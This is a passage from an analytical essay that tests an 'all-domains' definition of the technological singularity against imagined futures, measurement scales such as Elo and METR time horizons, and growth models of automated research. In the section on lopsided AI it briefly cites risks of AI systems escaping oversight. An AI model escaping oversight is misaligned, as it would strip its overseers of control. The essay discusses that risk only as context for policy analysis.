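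Any real list of domains is finite, but it gets longer over time. If automated researchers opened one new field a year, each harder than the last, the fields on the list would always have a common floor on progress, but that floor would keep sinking. A fixed list solves this problem but leaves out any field that opens later, as a list drawn up in 1900 would have left out computer science.

Some definitions do not cover every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Danaylov quotes, defined superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains in "practically every field", which allows for a few exceptions but doesn't give a number. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity", one of which requires only that progress become infinite in "some domain". Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find this plausible.

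A weighted average is the most practical option. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines the results of many AI tests into a single scale. But an average lets one domain make up for another, and it can accelerate when no domain does. If ten domains start at 1, and one grows by 40% a year while the other nine never move, their simple average grows by 4% in the first year, by about 30% in the eleventh, and eventually by almost 40%, because the one moving domain comes to dominate the total. The average would therefore satisfy even the rising-rate reading.

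The other ambiguity is about time. If "does not stagnate" means forever, a single slow century in the distant future would disqualify everything before it. If it means over a stated period, the floor has to be stated in advance too, because someone who chose it afterwards could set it low enough to pass any rising curve. Over any finite number of years, a measure that always rises has a positive smallest yearly growth rate, just as a finite list of domains has a common floor. Even 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>, which levels off towards 1, grows by at least 0.007% a year between the first year and the tenth.

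The floor and the period together set the minimum total gain. Over ten years, a floor of 2% a year guarantees a total gain of only 22%, while a floor of 30% guarantees almost a fourteenfold improvement.

### Four test cases

The table applies the definition to four imaginary futures, assuming a fixed list of domains, a floor of 1% a year and no end date. The other columns show how the three schools from Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would probably judge each future.

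| Case | All-domains definition | Accelerating change | Event horizon | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady automation: machines do all research, and every domain grows by 2% a year | Yes | Barely, since growth is exponential but slow | Only if the machines are smarter than people | No |
| Lopsided AI: AI soars past human ability while medicine stands still | No | In part, since computing fits the curve and medicine doesn't | Yes | Yes |
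| Human boom: unenhanced people drive accelerating progress everywhere | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden completion: a superintelligence solves nearly everything in a year, and little is left to discover | No | Only until progress levels off | Yes | Yes |

Steady automation is the only one of the four that meets the definition, yet it wouldn't show up on a chart of economic growth. Jones reports in *AI and Our Economic Future* that the US economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. In this scenario, machines take over research and growth continues at the same rate. Progress in some fields would even slow down. The number of transistors on a chip used to grow by about 41% a year, so chips that improve by 2% a year would have almost stopped improving by the industry's own standards. They would still meet the definition, because it doesn't compare a domain's rate of progress with its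 past rate.

Whether automation could leave the pace of progress unchanged depends on how much research labour better AI adds and how much harder new ideas become to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this balance with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI research is fully automated, progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A steady pace under automation would then require either a coincidence or much lower returns than these, offset by something else.

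Exponential growth could also result from policy. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models what happens if people move a growing share of the automated workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety. With the paper's central values, moving 47% of the workforce by the time AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as capable, turns a finite-time singularity into exponential growth. Moving the workforce faster makes growth polynomial, so the growth rate falls towards zero and the definition no longer applies. Moving a constant share only delays the singularity. The model covers only AI capability.

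Steady automation could arguably be called a singularity, because if machines did all the research, people would have lost a role they have always had, whatever the pace of progress. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises steadily past a fixed human level without any acceleration in progress. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) similarly defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and notes that the growth leading up to it may be linear or slower. But both describe machines that overtake people, whereas steady automation requires only that machines replace researchers, which they could do by being cheaper.

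### AI without medicine, and progress without AI

AI that automates progress in only some domains would not count as a singularity, because the definition requires automated progress in every domain that does not stagnate. Many researchers would still call it an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* includes a type in which improvements in AI software alone are enough for rapid and accelerating AI progress, without new chips or progress in other fields, such as drug development.

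Chan and colleagues give reasons to take the case seriously. They think AI could become superhuman in narrow domains, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it is superhuman in general. They write that even AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They contrast viruses, which copy themselves, with vaccines, which someone has to manufacture and give to one person at a time.

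Kendiukhov takes the opposite view. He defines a strong singularity as a finite-time singularity in machine intelligence, and argues that if it happens, every other kind of singularity has happened too. This doesn't follow for the all-domains definition. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a narrow measure can become infinite while a broader one stays finite. An AI system with unlimited computing power might still do badly at tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically, since much of its training depends on such scores. Kendiukhov's argument is more convincing if "intelligence" includes the ability to get results in every field, but then the argument is circular.

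Whether the definition should exclude lopsided AI depends on its purpose. A patient waiting for a cure has good reason to say that the singularity hasn't come. But the exclusion is dangerous for a government worried about losing control of AI, because the risks that Chan and colleagues describe, such as AI systems escaping oversight or a state gaining a decisive military lead, don't require progress in medicine. If the definition used a weighted average of progress across domains instead of requiring progress in every domain, lopsided AI would easily qualify, provided that the AI grew fast enough to dominate the average.

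The human boom fails only the automation condition, though where to draw the line between human and automated research is a separate problem. The past looked somewhat like such a boom. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which larger populations contain more talented people, who improve technology, which supports still larger populations. This produces hyperbolic growth without machine intelligence. Kremer fitted the model to total population over a very long stretch of human history, not to progress in separate fields.

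Under this definition, two worlds with identical progress in every field could be classified differently depending on whether that progress was automated. Anissimov would approve, because "human-driven progress" is among the things he excludes in the passage that Danaylov quotes. The distinction would matter less to Kurzweil, whose law already covers human research.

### Why sudden completion fails

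The definition's most damaging result concerns sudden completion, because that is close to what many people imagine when they hear "singularity". In the strong claim published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the intelligence explosion ends when it hits physical limits. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, expects an explosion to stop when the available matter has become the best possible computer. He thinks an Earth-sized computer of this kind would reasonably approximate a true singularity. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about life in a "solved world" at technological maturity, where no practical purpose requires human effort.

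None of these futures counts as a singularity under the all-domains definition, because in each one an enormous burst of progress is followed by very little.

In Ord's sketch of how the burst might unfold, people do the research at first and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until it levels off near some ceiling. In this scenario, AI capability could satisfy the growth condition until growth levels off.

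Progress never satisfies the condition in a simpler model that Sandberg describes, where knowledge follows a logistic curve. Its growth rate is proportional to how much remains to be discovered, so the rate falls from the first discovery onwards. The singularity in this model would be the inflexion point, where knowledge grows by the largest amount per year. By then, half of everything knowable is known, and the growth rate is half what it was at the start.

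The definition also favours slow machines over fast ones. Suppose a field can improve a millionfold before it reaches a hard limit. Machines that improved it by exactly 2% a year could continue for about 700 years, while at 30% a year they would reach the limit in about 53. A superintelligence that made all the progress in one year would stop meeting the definition in the second. If the definition requires progress to continue forever, all three eventually fail to meet it, starting with the fastest.

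### Finished domains and stagnant ones

A domain is finished if nothing in it remains to improve, as with noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly. It is stagnant if plenty remains to improve but no human or machine is improving it, as with a disease for which no treatment has got better in thirty years. *P* is flat in both cases, so the fixed-rate reading treats a complete success the same as a failure.

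Telling a finished field from a stagnant one requires knowing why progress stopped. Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion. Some are limits of the world, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Others are limits of the method, such as silicon chips that fall far short of what physics allows, or training data that lacks information about some subjects. A field that stops at a limit of the world is finished, but one that stops because the data ran out is stagnant, and a different approach might restart progress. Even very intelligent researchers might not know which kind of limit they had reached.

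Finishing a domain can look like a singularity. An AI system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails about once in 10 tasks. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. If it becomes perfect, its success rate stops at 100% while the number of tasks per failure goes to infinity. Both numbers describe the same event, so whether it looks like a singularity depends on which scale is used.

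Whether a field is finished also depends on the measure, since it could run out of discoveries while its costs kept falling every year. Ord notes that even if one system completed every task in a test perfectly, others might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Sandberg makes a related point that in the logistic model, other kinds of value might keep growing after knowledge has reached its limit.

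### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious way to exclude steady automation is to require a jump in the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. The pace need not keep rising after the jump. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek include a permanent, one-time increase in the growth rate among the possible effects of AI. They compare it to the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to a little over 2% a year.

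This repair requires a record of each domain's earlier pace. A new field has no such record, and in a field that was making no progress, any progress would be an infinite speedup. "Ten times faster" is also ambiguous. If it means doing a decade's work in a year, a chip industry that doubles its output per dollar every two years would have to improve 32-fold in one year. If it means multiplying the annual growth rate by ten, the industry would only have to improve about fivefold. For a field that grows by 2% a year, the two interpretations hardly differ.

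The jump should also not have to be sudden. AISafety.info says the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a continuous takeoff that still ends in hyperbolic growth. Requiring a visible break would exclude his scenario, so a better test compares the pace well before automation with the pace well after it. Even with this test, requiring a jump would not make sudden completion qualify, and adding the requirement to the original definition would leave none of the four cases qualifying.

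Requiring growth above the floor for ten years instead of forever would still exclude sudden completion, which has one year of very fast growth and then nine below the floor. The definition has to set a minimum for the total gain over the decade instead of for each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a model, arguing that research effort from AI is likely to grow fast enough to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. For a domain that used to grow by 2% a year, a century's worth is a sevenfold gain, which needs an average of about 22% a year for a decade. A superintelligence that produced the whole gain in the first year would pass, but steady automation would fall far short.

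The drawback is that the definition would no longer rule out stagnation, so it would describe an episode rather than the lasting state of the world described by the original. A civilisation that made a century of progress in ten years and then collapsed would have had a singularity. Growth would not have to be exponential either, since one leap could supply the whole gain.

The last repair exempts finished domains, some of which never had room for a sevenfold gain. It needs a margin, because a field can approach its limit without reaching it, as 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup> does. It also needs independent evidence of where the limit is, or anyone claiming that the singularity had arrived could declare every stagnant field finished. If every domain were finished, the world would satisfy the definition permanently despite making no progress, because there would be no unfinished domains left to test.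 In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom treats that sort of future separately as "plateau", one of four families of scenarios, alongside extinction, recurrent collapse and posthumanity.

With these repairs, the definition requires roughly that, within ten years and without human research work, every domain on a fixed list either makes at least as much progress as it would have made in a century at its earlier pace, or comes within a stated margin of a known limit. Sudden completion counts if the few remaining problems don't keep any listed domain from qualifying. Steady automation and the human boom do not count. Anyone using this version has to choose and defend the list, the earlier pace, the period and the margin.

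Lopsided AI, which advances some domains but not others, also fails the definition. Changing the required pace or duration of progress would not help, because some domains make no progress at all. Including lopsided AI would mean dropping "every" from the definition, and what it described would then be hard to distinguish from an ordinary intelligence explosion.

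## Can progress in different domains be measured on one scale?

The all-domains definition needs a progress measure for every domain. A shared minimum of 1% progress a year for chess, batteries and medicine makes sense only if 1% means something comparable in each of them, and often it doesn't. People can measure the same improvements on several scales, and progress that is exponential on one may be linear on another.

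### Chess ratings and error rates

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. If a program gains 100 points every year, its progress looks linear. Some AI papers have described progress in chess that way. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a more fundamental quantity, the player's strength. In the underlying model, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Leaving draws aside, a player three times as strong as an opponent wins three games for every one lost. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant.

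A gain of 100 points therefore multiplies the odds of winning by 10<sup>100/400</sup>, or about 1.78, whatever the rating was before. Ten such gains multiply the odds by about 316. The table shows this for a program that starts with the same rating as an opponent who never improves.

| Year | Elo rating | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
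| 2 | 2,200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |

The rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the chance of winning levels off just below 100%. Although all three columns describe the same games, the program meets the definition's growth condition only if we measure its odds.

An Elo rating probably has no meaningful growth rate, because only differences between ratings matter. Going from 2,000 to 2,100 is a 5% increase, but if the chess authorities added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the same improvement would be 3.3% and every prediction would stay the same. Percentage growth is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as weight or cost. For a rating of 2,000 to grow by 5% a year, it would have to gain 100 points, then 105, then 110, and the odds of beating a fixed opponent would have to grow super-exponentially.

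The same goes for the AI system that improved from 90% to 99% to 99.9% correct. Its progress is either exponential or slowing, depending on the measure. The number of tasks it completes per failure grows tenfold with each improvement, but the number it gets right grows by 10% and then by only 0.9%.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Someone who asks the system single questions will barely notice the improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy. But suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent, the 90% system finishes about one job in 38,000, the 99% system finishes 37% of them, and the 99.9% system finishes 90%, so the second improvement makes the system dependable for such jobs.

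The measured rate of growth also depends on the unit of time. Hutter repeats an argument that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AI systems running on those computers do the research, two years of work take two calendar years at first, then one, then six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four calendar years. The same growth is therefore exponential when measured in years of work but reaches a finite-time singularity when measured in calendar years. Hutter asks whether anyone who sped up along with everything else would notice an explosion. The definition presumably refers to calendar years, since the people using it live by them, but it would have to specify this.

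### Which facts survive a change of scale

Some changes of scale affect growth rates more than others. Converting watt-hours to joules leaves growth rates unchanged because it multiplies every value by the same number. Squaring a measure changes its growth rate. If the diameter of the largest telescope mirror grew by 3% a year, its area would grow by about 6%, so telescopes would pass a 5% floor on area and fail it on diameter. Both measures would still grow exponentially, but taking the logarithm of either would make its growth linear, as the chess example showed.

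| Change of scale | Example | Same growth rate? | Still exponential? | Still infinite at the same date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New unit | Watt-hours to joules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power | Mirror diameter to mirror area | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logarithm | Odds of winning to Elo rating | No | No | Yes |
| Bounded scale | Tasks per failure to percentage correct | No | No | No |

The last column shows Ord's main result on measurement. He calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. If one becomes infinite at a definite date, so does the other. For example, the hyperbola 1/(1 − *t*) reaches 10 at *t* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Its base-10 logarithm is 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it still passes every finite level before *t* = 1.

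The choice of scale is a problem for the all-domains definition because the definition requires exponential growth, which can disappear on a logarithmic scale. A finite-time singularity would survive a switch to any similar measure, but the definition doesn't require one. The stagnation condition also depends entirely on the scale under its fixed-rate reading, though the weak "always rising" reading holds on any scale that ranks results in the same order.

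Anyone who claims that "progress in mathematics is exponential" needs to say what they are counting. Arguing about which scale is more natural may not help. Ord notes that AI researchers rarely discuss the question, and he leaves open whether it has an answer.

### Infinities that come from the measure

A coordinate singularity is an infinity or breakdown in the way something is described, not in the thing itself. Longitude has one at the North Pole, where a single step across the pole changes a walker's longitude by 180 degrees even though nothing physically unusual happens. Ord takes the idea from the physics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had singularities at the edge and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that better coordinates remove the one at the edge, but no change of coordinates removes the one at the centre.

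If a system never fails, its number of tasks per failure is infinite. This is a coordinate singularity, and Ord stresses that a measure can become infinite in this way without anything impossible happening.

A well-known measure of AI progress could behave like this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Ord describes the growth of time horizons in recent years as exponential or perhaps faster.

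A simple model shows how a time horizon could become infinite. Suppose a system has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 10 hours. It then completes a quarter of 20-hour tasks. If its developers halve the chance of a mistake, the horizon doubles to 20 hours, and the system completes half of those tasks. If they halve it twice more, the horizon quadruples to 80 hours, but success on 20-hour tasks only rises from 50% to 84%. If they eliminate fatal mistakes, the success rate reaches its maximum of 100% and the horizon becomes infinite.

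An infinite time horizon would be a great achievement, but it would apply only to tasks like those in METR's test, which Ord describes as routine professional work on a computer. The system might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or creative work. Ord adds that the time horizon measures duration, not speed, so an infinite one would not necessarily make AI systems build their successors faster. General ability and the time horizon are not "similar" measures in his sense.

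Hutter similarly separates "numerical intelligence", such as an IQ score, from what we would intuitively call intelligence. One can explode without the other.

### Money as a common scale

Money might be the missing common scale. It has a true zero, unlike Elo, and most technologies have a price. If batteries store 10% more energy per dollar each year and computers do 40% more calculations per dollar, the two percentages at least share a denominator.

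Engineers often measure performance this way already. Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues gathered 71 performance measures for 28 technologies. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), which reuses the data, notes that the measures typically give performance per dollar or per unit of another constraint, such as volume, and that the choice of constraint makes little difference to the yearly rate of improvement. This is the best evidence that the choice of scale matters less in practice than it could in principle. But these measures all have a true zero and a physical quantity in the numerator, so their agreement tells us little about chess or theorem proving, where there is no obvious quantity of that kind.

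Comparing prices over time also requires holding quality constant. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) do this by choosing a test score and tracking the cheapest way to reach it. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

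Measuring progress by falling cost works only for things that someone could already buy. Before any AI system could score 75%, no amount of money could buy that score from one, so its price fell from infinity to a finite number when the first system achieved it. Most of what people hope for from a singularity, such as a cure for a disease that has none, would arrive in the same way, so a cost measure could track progress only after the breakthrough.

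Prices also differ from costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, a reader of their work, raised the opposite worry that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are funding part of the fall in prices. Another reader argued that a test score is cheap compared with finished work, which also needs retries, checking and a person to approve it. This reader expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

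Economic value would cover both breakthroughs and price cuts, because one can ask what people would pay for a cure. But progress can shrink value measured by sales. If light becomes a thousand times cheaper and people use a hundred times more of it, spending on light falls by 90%. Economists can instead estimate how much people would have been willing to pay. The gain from cheaper light is large by that measure, but nobody observes willingness to pay directly, and it gives more weight to the wishes of the rich. A proof in pure mathematics has no market price under either method.

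Money is therefore a workable scale for established products with a stable use. It is least useful for discoveries, which are the most important thing to measure in an account of automated research.

### How fast technologies improve

Magee and his colleagues found that all 28 technologies they studied improved roughly exponentially over the long run, but at very different speeds. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives the range as 3.1% to 65% a year. Piston engine power per dollar, for example, grew by about 7% a year between 1896 and 1971.

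These are trends in the best performance achieved so far. Using them avoids the common mistake of thinking a technology has stalled because one company's product has leveled off, when a rival's is still improving. It also means the measure can never fall, since a record stands until someone beats it.

Long performance records are rare, so Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to estimate improvement rates for technologies without them. They began with 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015, which patent offices had classified under two systems, one American and one international. The researchers paired every class in one system with every class in the other and counted the patents each pair shared. The two classes for internal-combustion engines shared 20,575 patents, which suggests a real technology.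 The classes for image projectors and electrical switchboards shared 2, fewer than the roughly 9 expected by chance, so the researchers discarded that pair. After they assigned each patent to the largest group it belonged to and dropped groups with fewer than 100 patents, 1,757 domains remained, containing 97% of the patents.

The speed estimates come from patent citations. A patent is central if it often lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Technologies with central patents tend to improve faster, possibly because they draw more on advances elsewhere. Singh and colleagues fitted this relationship to 30 technologies with measured performance. If *X* is a domain's average centrality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated yearly rate is *e*<sup>6.217*X* − 4.974</sup>, multiplied by a correction that can only raise it. For a domain with *X* at 0.5, the rate is about 15%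 a year before the correction.

The estimates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8% a year, for software that manages networks. Most of the fastest domains are software. Taken at face value, the estimates put all 1,757 domains above a floor of 1% a year, with people doing the research. That would support Kurzweil's view that technology has been growing exponentially all along.

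But the method can't identify any domain as stagnant, however little progress its engineers make, because the formula gives 0.7% a year even when *X* is at its minimum of 0. The formula also gives each domain a single constant rate, which assumes exponential growth instead of testing for it. The estimates are most useful for ranking technologies, and they can't show that none has stalled.

The most extreme estimates are the least certain. The fastest of the 28 technologies with measured performance improved by 65% a year, so an estimate of 228.8% lies far outside the range of Magee's earlier data. Singh and colleagues also say that researchers have rarely if ever measured long-run performance in software or clinical medicine, where good measurements would be among the most useful for resolving a dispute about the singularity.

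### Cheap AI and expensive drugs

AI has had the fastest price decline on record. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Prices fell more slowly for games, at 7-fold to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16-fold to 19-fold. They estimated the overall pace at four times that of DNA sequencing, six times that of computing, 18 times that of lithium batteries, and 54 times that of electricity in the century up to 1973.

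Even "18 times faster" depends on a scale. The multiples make sense if they compare doublings per year. On that reading, what a dollar buys doubles about every three months for AI and every five years for batteries. If the multiples compared yearly growth factors instead, AI's factor of 13 would imply a factor of 13/18 for batteries, which is less than 1 and would mean that batteries had become more expensive.

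The 13-fold figure is an average, and the price of a given score falls more slowly as the score gets older. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches the score, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. The overall pace has stayed high because AI keeps reaching new scores. Strictly speaking, the price of any particular score has not fallen exponentially, because its rate of decline has not been constant. Battery prices fall far more slowly but may fit the mathematical definition better.

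Drug research is the standard example of slow progress. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell and colleagues, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. The paper named this trend Eroom's law, from Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Scannell and other colleagues, reported that the decline had ended around 2010 and that productivity had since partly recovered. The recovery was small compared with the earlier fall of about 80-fold.

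The table compares these cases. The doubling times for AI, DNA sequencing, computing, batteries and electricity are calculated from Roodman and Bye's multiples.

| Domain | Measure | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Fixed test score per dollar | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | Output per dollar | 13 months |
| Computing | Output per dollar | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries | Output per dollar | 5 years |
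| Piston engines, 1896–1971 | Power per dollar | 10 years |
| Electricity, up to 1973 | Output per dollar | 15 years |
| Hair removal and wrinkle treatment | Performance, estimated from patents | 37 years |
| Drug research, 1950–2010 | New drugs per research dollar | Halved every 9 years |

The AI and electricity figures measure the price of something that already exists, while the drug figure in the bottom row measures the cost of discovering something new, so they aren't comparable, although people often compare them. A drug figure comparable to the AI one would track the price of an established drug, which tends to drop sharply once its patent expires and competitors can copy it. Alternatively, one could compare the cost of discovering a drug with what AI companies spend on research for each new advance. AI might look much less impressive on that measure, because these companies' research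 spending has grown enormously.

A fall in drugs per dollar is also compatible with progress in medicine. Suppose regulators approve 40 new drugs every year, doctors already have 1,600, and research spending grows by 8% a year. Drugs per research dollar then fall by about 7% a year, which halves them every nine years. Approvals stay flat, while the stock of available drugs grows by 2.5% in the first year and more slowly after that. Medicine is declining, standing still or advancing, depending on which of these we use to measure progress. None of them measures whether patients live longer, because a pill that cures a fatal disease and a minor variation on an old drug each count as one drug.

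Drug research would fail the definition if progress were measured per dollar. Because the definition requires every domain to qualify, that one failure would be enough to rule out a singularity, whether or not a slow domain holds back the others. Whether a singularity has occurred could therefore depend on who chooses the measure for medicine.

### Counting solved problems in mathematics

Progress in mathematics seems easier to count, because a conjecture is either proved or not. Mathematics has also changed faster in 2026 than any other field of research. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of its internal Claude models.

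djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured the change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. At most 31 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so the pace has risen at least 70-fold.

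djbinder found no evidence that the AI results came disproportionately from problems that a single counterexample could settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

No other domain has such clear evidence of a jump. But a jump is a single step, and the count of solved problems can't keep growing exponentially for long. If it doubled every six months from 32, it would reach 100 in about ten months, leaving no unsolved problems on the list.

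"Exponential" could instead describe the decline in the number of unsolved problems. Suppose researchers solve 32% of the remaining problems every six months. The number left falls from 100 to 68, 46, 31 and 21, halving about every 11 months, and its reciprocal grows by a steady 47% each half-year. Yet the number solved in each period falls from 32 to 22, 15 and 10, so anyone counting breakthroughs would report that mathematics was slowing down. When someone solves the last problem, the reciprocal becomes infinite, which would be another coordinate singularity.

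The count also depends on who draws up the list. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance instead of mentions. Language models compare problems in pairs, a statistical model turns their judgments into a ranking of 1,273 problems, and the website lists the first 500. A large part of an open problem can have its own entry, so one proof might remove several entries or only one, depending on how finely the compilers divided the subject.

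Partial solutions make the count even less clear. The edition of 6 October marks 238 of the 500 problems as open and another 243 as open with some cases solved. In the same week, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems after posing about 4,000 to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The total solved was therefore about 234, or about 335 if special cases count.

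Bookkeeping can also create apparent progress. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier, and people had only just rediscovered or checked the solutions. A graph of the website's totals would therefore overstate how many problems were newly solved in that period.

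A list that keeps growing would avoid the ceiling of 100, but the number of problems solved could not grow exponentially for long unless the number of good problems posed did too. If mathematicians came up with 50 good new problems a year, the number solved could eventually grow only linearly, by 50 a year, however capable the machines were.

That supply may be shrinking. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao says even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to produce results. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising questions to themselves.

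AI systems could pose and solve new problems in any quantity. The difficulty would be deciding which ones matter. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt describes a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and the volume of results explodes, but mathematical progress stalls. He presents this as a future to avoid, not a prediction. In that future, a count of theorems would meet the growth condition every year, though a measure of what mathematicians had learned, which nobody has built, might not.

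## Can progress continue without stagnating?

Progress keeps up its pace only if each improvement speeds up research by at least as much as it makes the next improvement harder to find. The standard model of this feedback, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes as its starting point, is a single equation:

*dA*/*dt* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

*A* is capability, *dA*/*dt* is how fast it rises, *k* is a positive constant, and *r* is the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 0, capable systems improve no faster than weak ones. Doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2.

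Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *kA*<sup>*r*−1</sup>. As *A* rises, the rate falls if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is 1, and rises without limit if *r* is above 1. The table shows what happens to a capability that starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year.

| *r* | Type of growth | Capability after 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 11 | 0.9% |
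| 0.5 | Quadratic | 36 | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | Slower than exponential | 1,024 | 5% |
| 1 | Exponential | 22,026 | 10% |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | Infinite in year 100 | – |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Infinite in year 10 | – |

When *r* is above 1 and *A* starts at 1, capability becomes infinite after 1/((*r* − 1)*k*) years. Kendiukhov derives a more general version of this formula.

Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case, because *r* has to be exactly 1. At 0.99 growth eventually fades, and at 1.01 it eventually explodes. But this can take a long time. With *r* at 0.9, a capability growing at 10% a year would take 900 years to slow to a floor of 1%, though its growth would never be strictly exponential.

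### Two drags on research

Economists usually add the size of the research workforce to the equation. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, *dA*/*dt* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>, where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity.

The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If *λ* is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When *β* is above 0, each 1% gain takes more work than the last.

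In this model, technology can keep growing exponentially only if the number of researchers does too. If that number grows by *g* per cent a year, technology growth settles at *λg*/*β* per cent a year. For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a *λ* of 0.75, a *β* of 2.4 and a research effort that grows by 4% a year, which together give 1.25% a year. Many combinations of *λ* and *β* allow exponential growth, so it doesn't require exact values.

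If AI systems do the research, the workforce is the available computing power multiplied by *A*, the efficiency with which the AI systems use it. Every improvement in *A* also enlarges the workforce, so the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. This exponent is the *r* of the basic equation. With a fixed stock of computers, progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and fades if it is smaller.

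When *λ* is smaller than *β*, people could still keep growth exponential by building more computers. If computing power grows by *g* per cent a year, efficiency growth settles at *λg*/(*β* − *λ*) per cent a year. Automated research can therefore avoid the knife edge too, but only while the stock of computers grows exponentially.

Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is really a model of a "labour explosion", because *A* measures how cheaply AI does research, not how intelligent it is. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

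### How much harder ideas get

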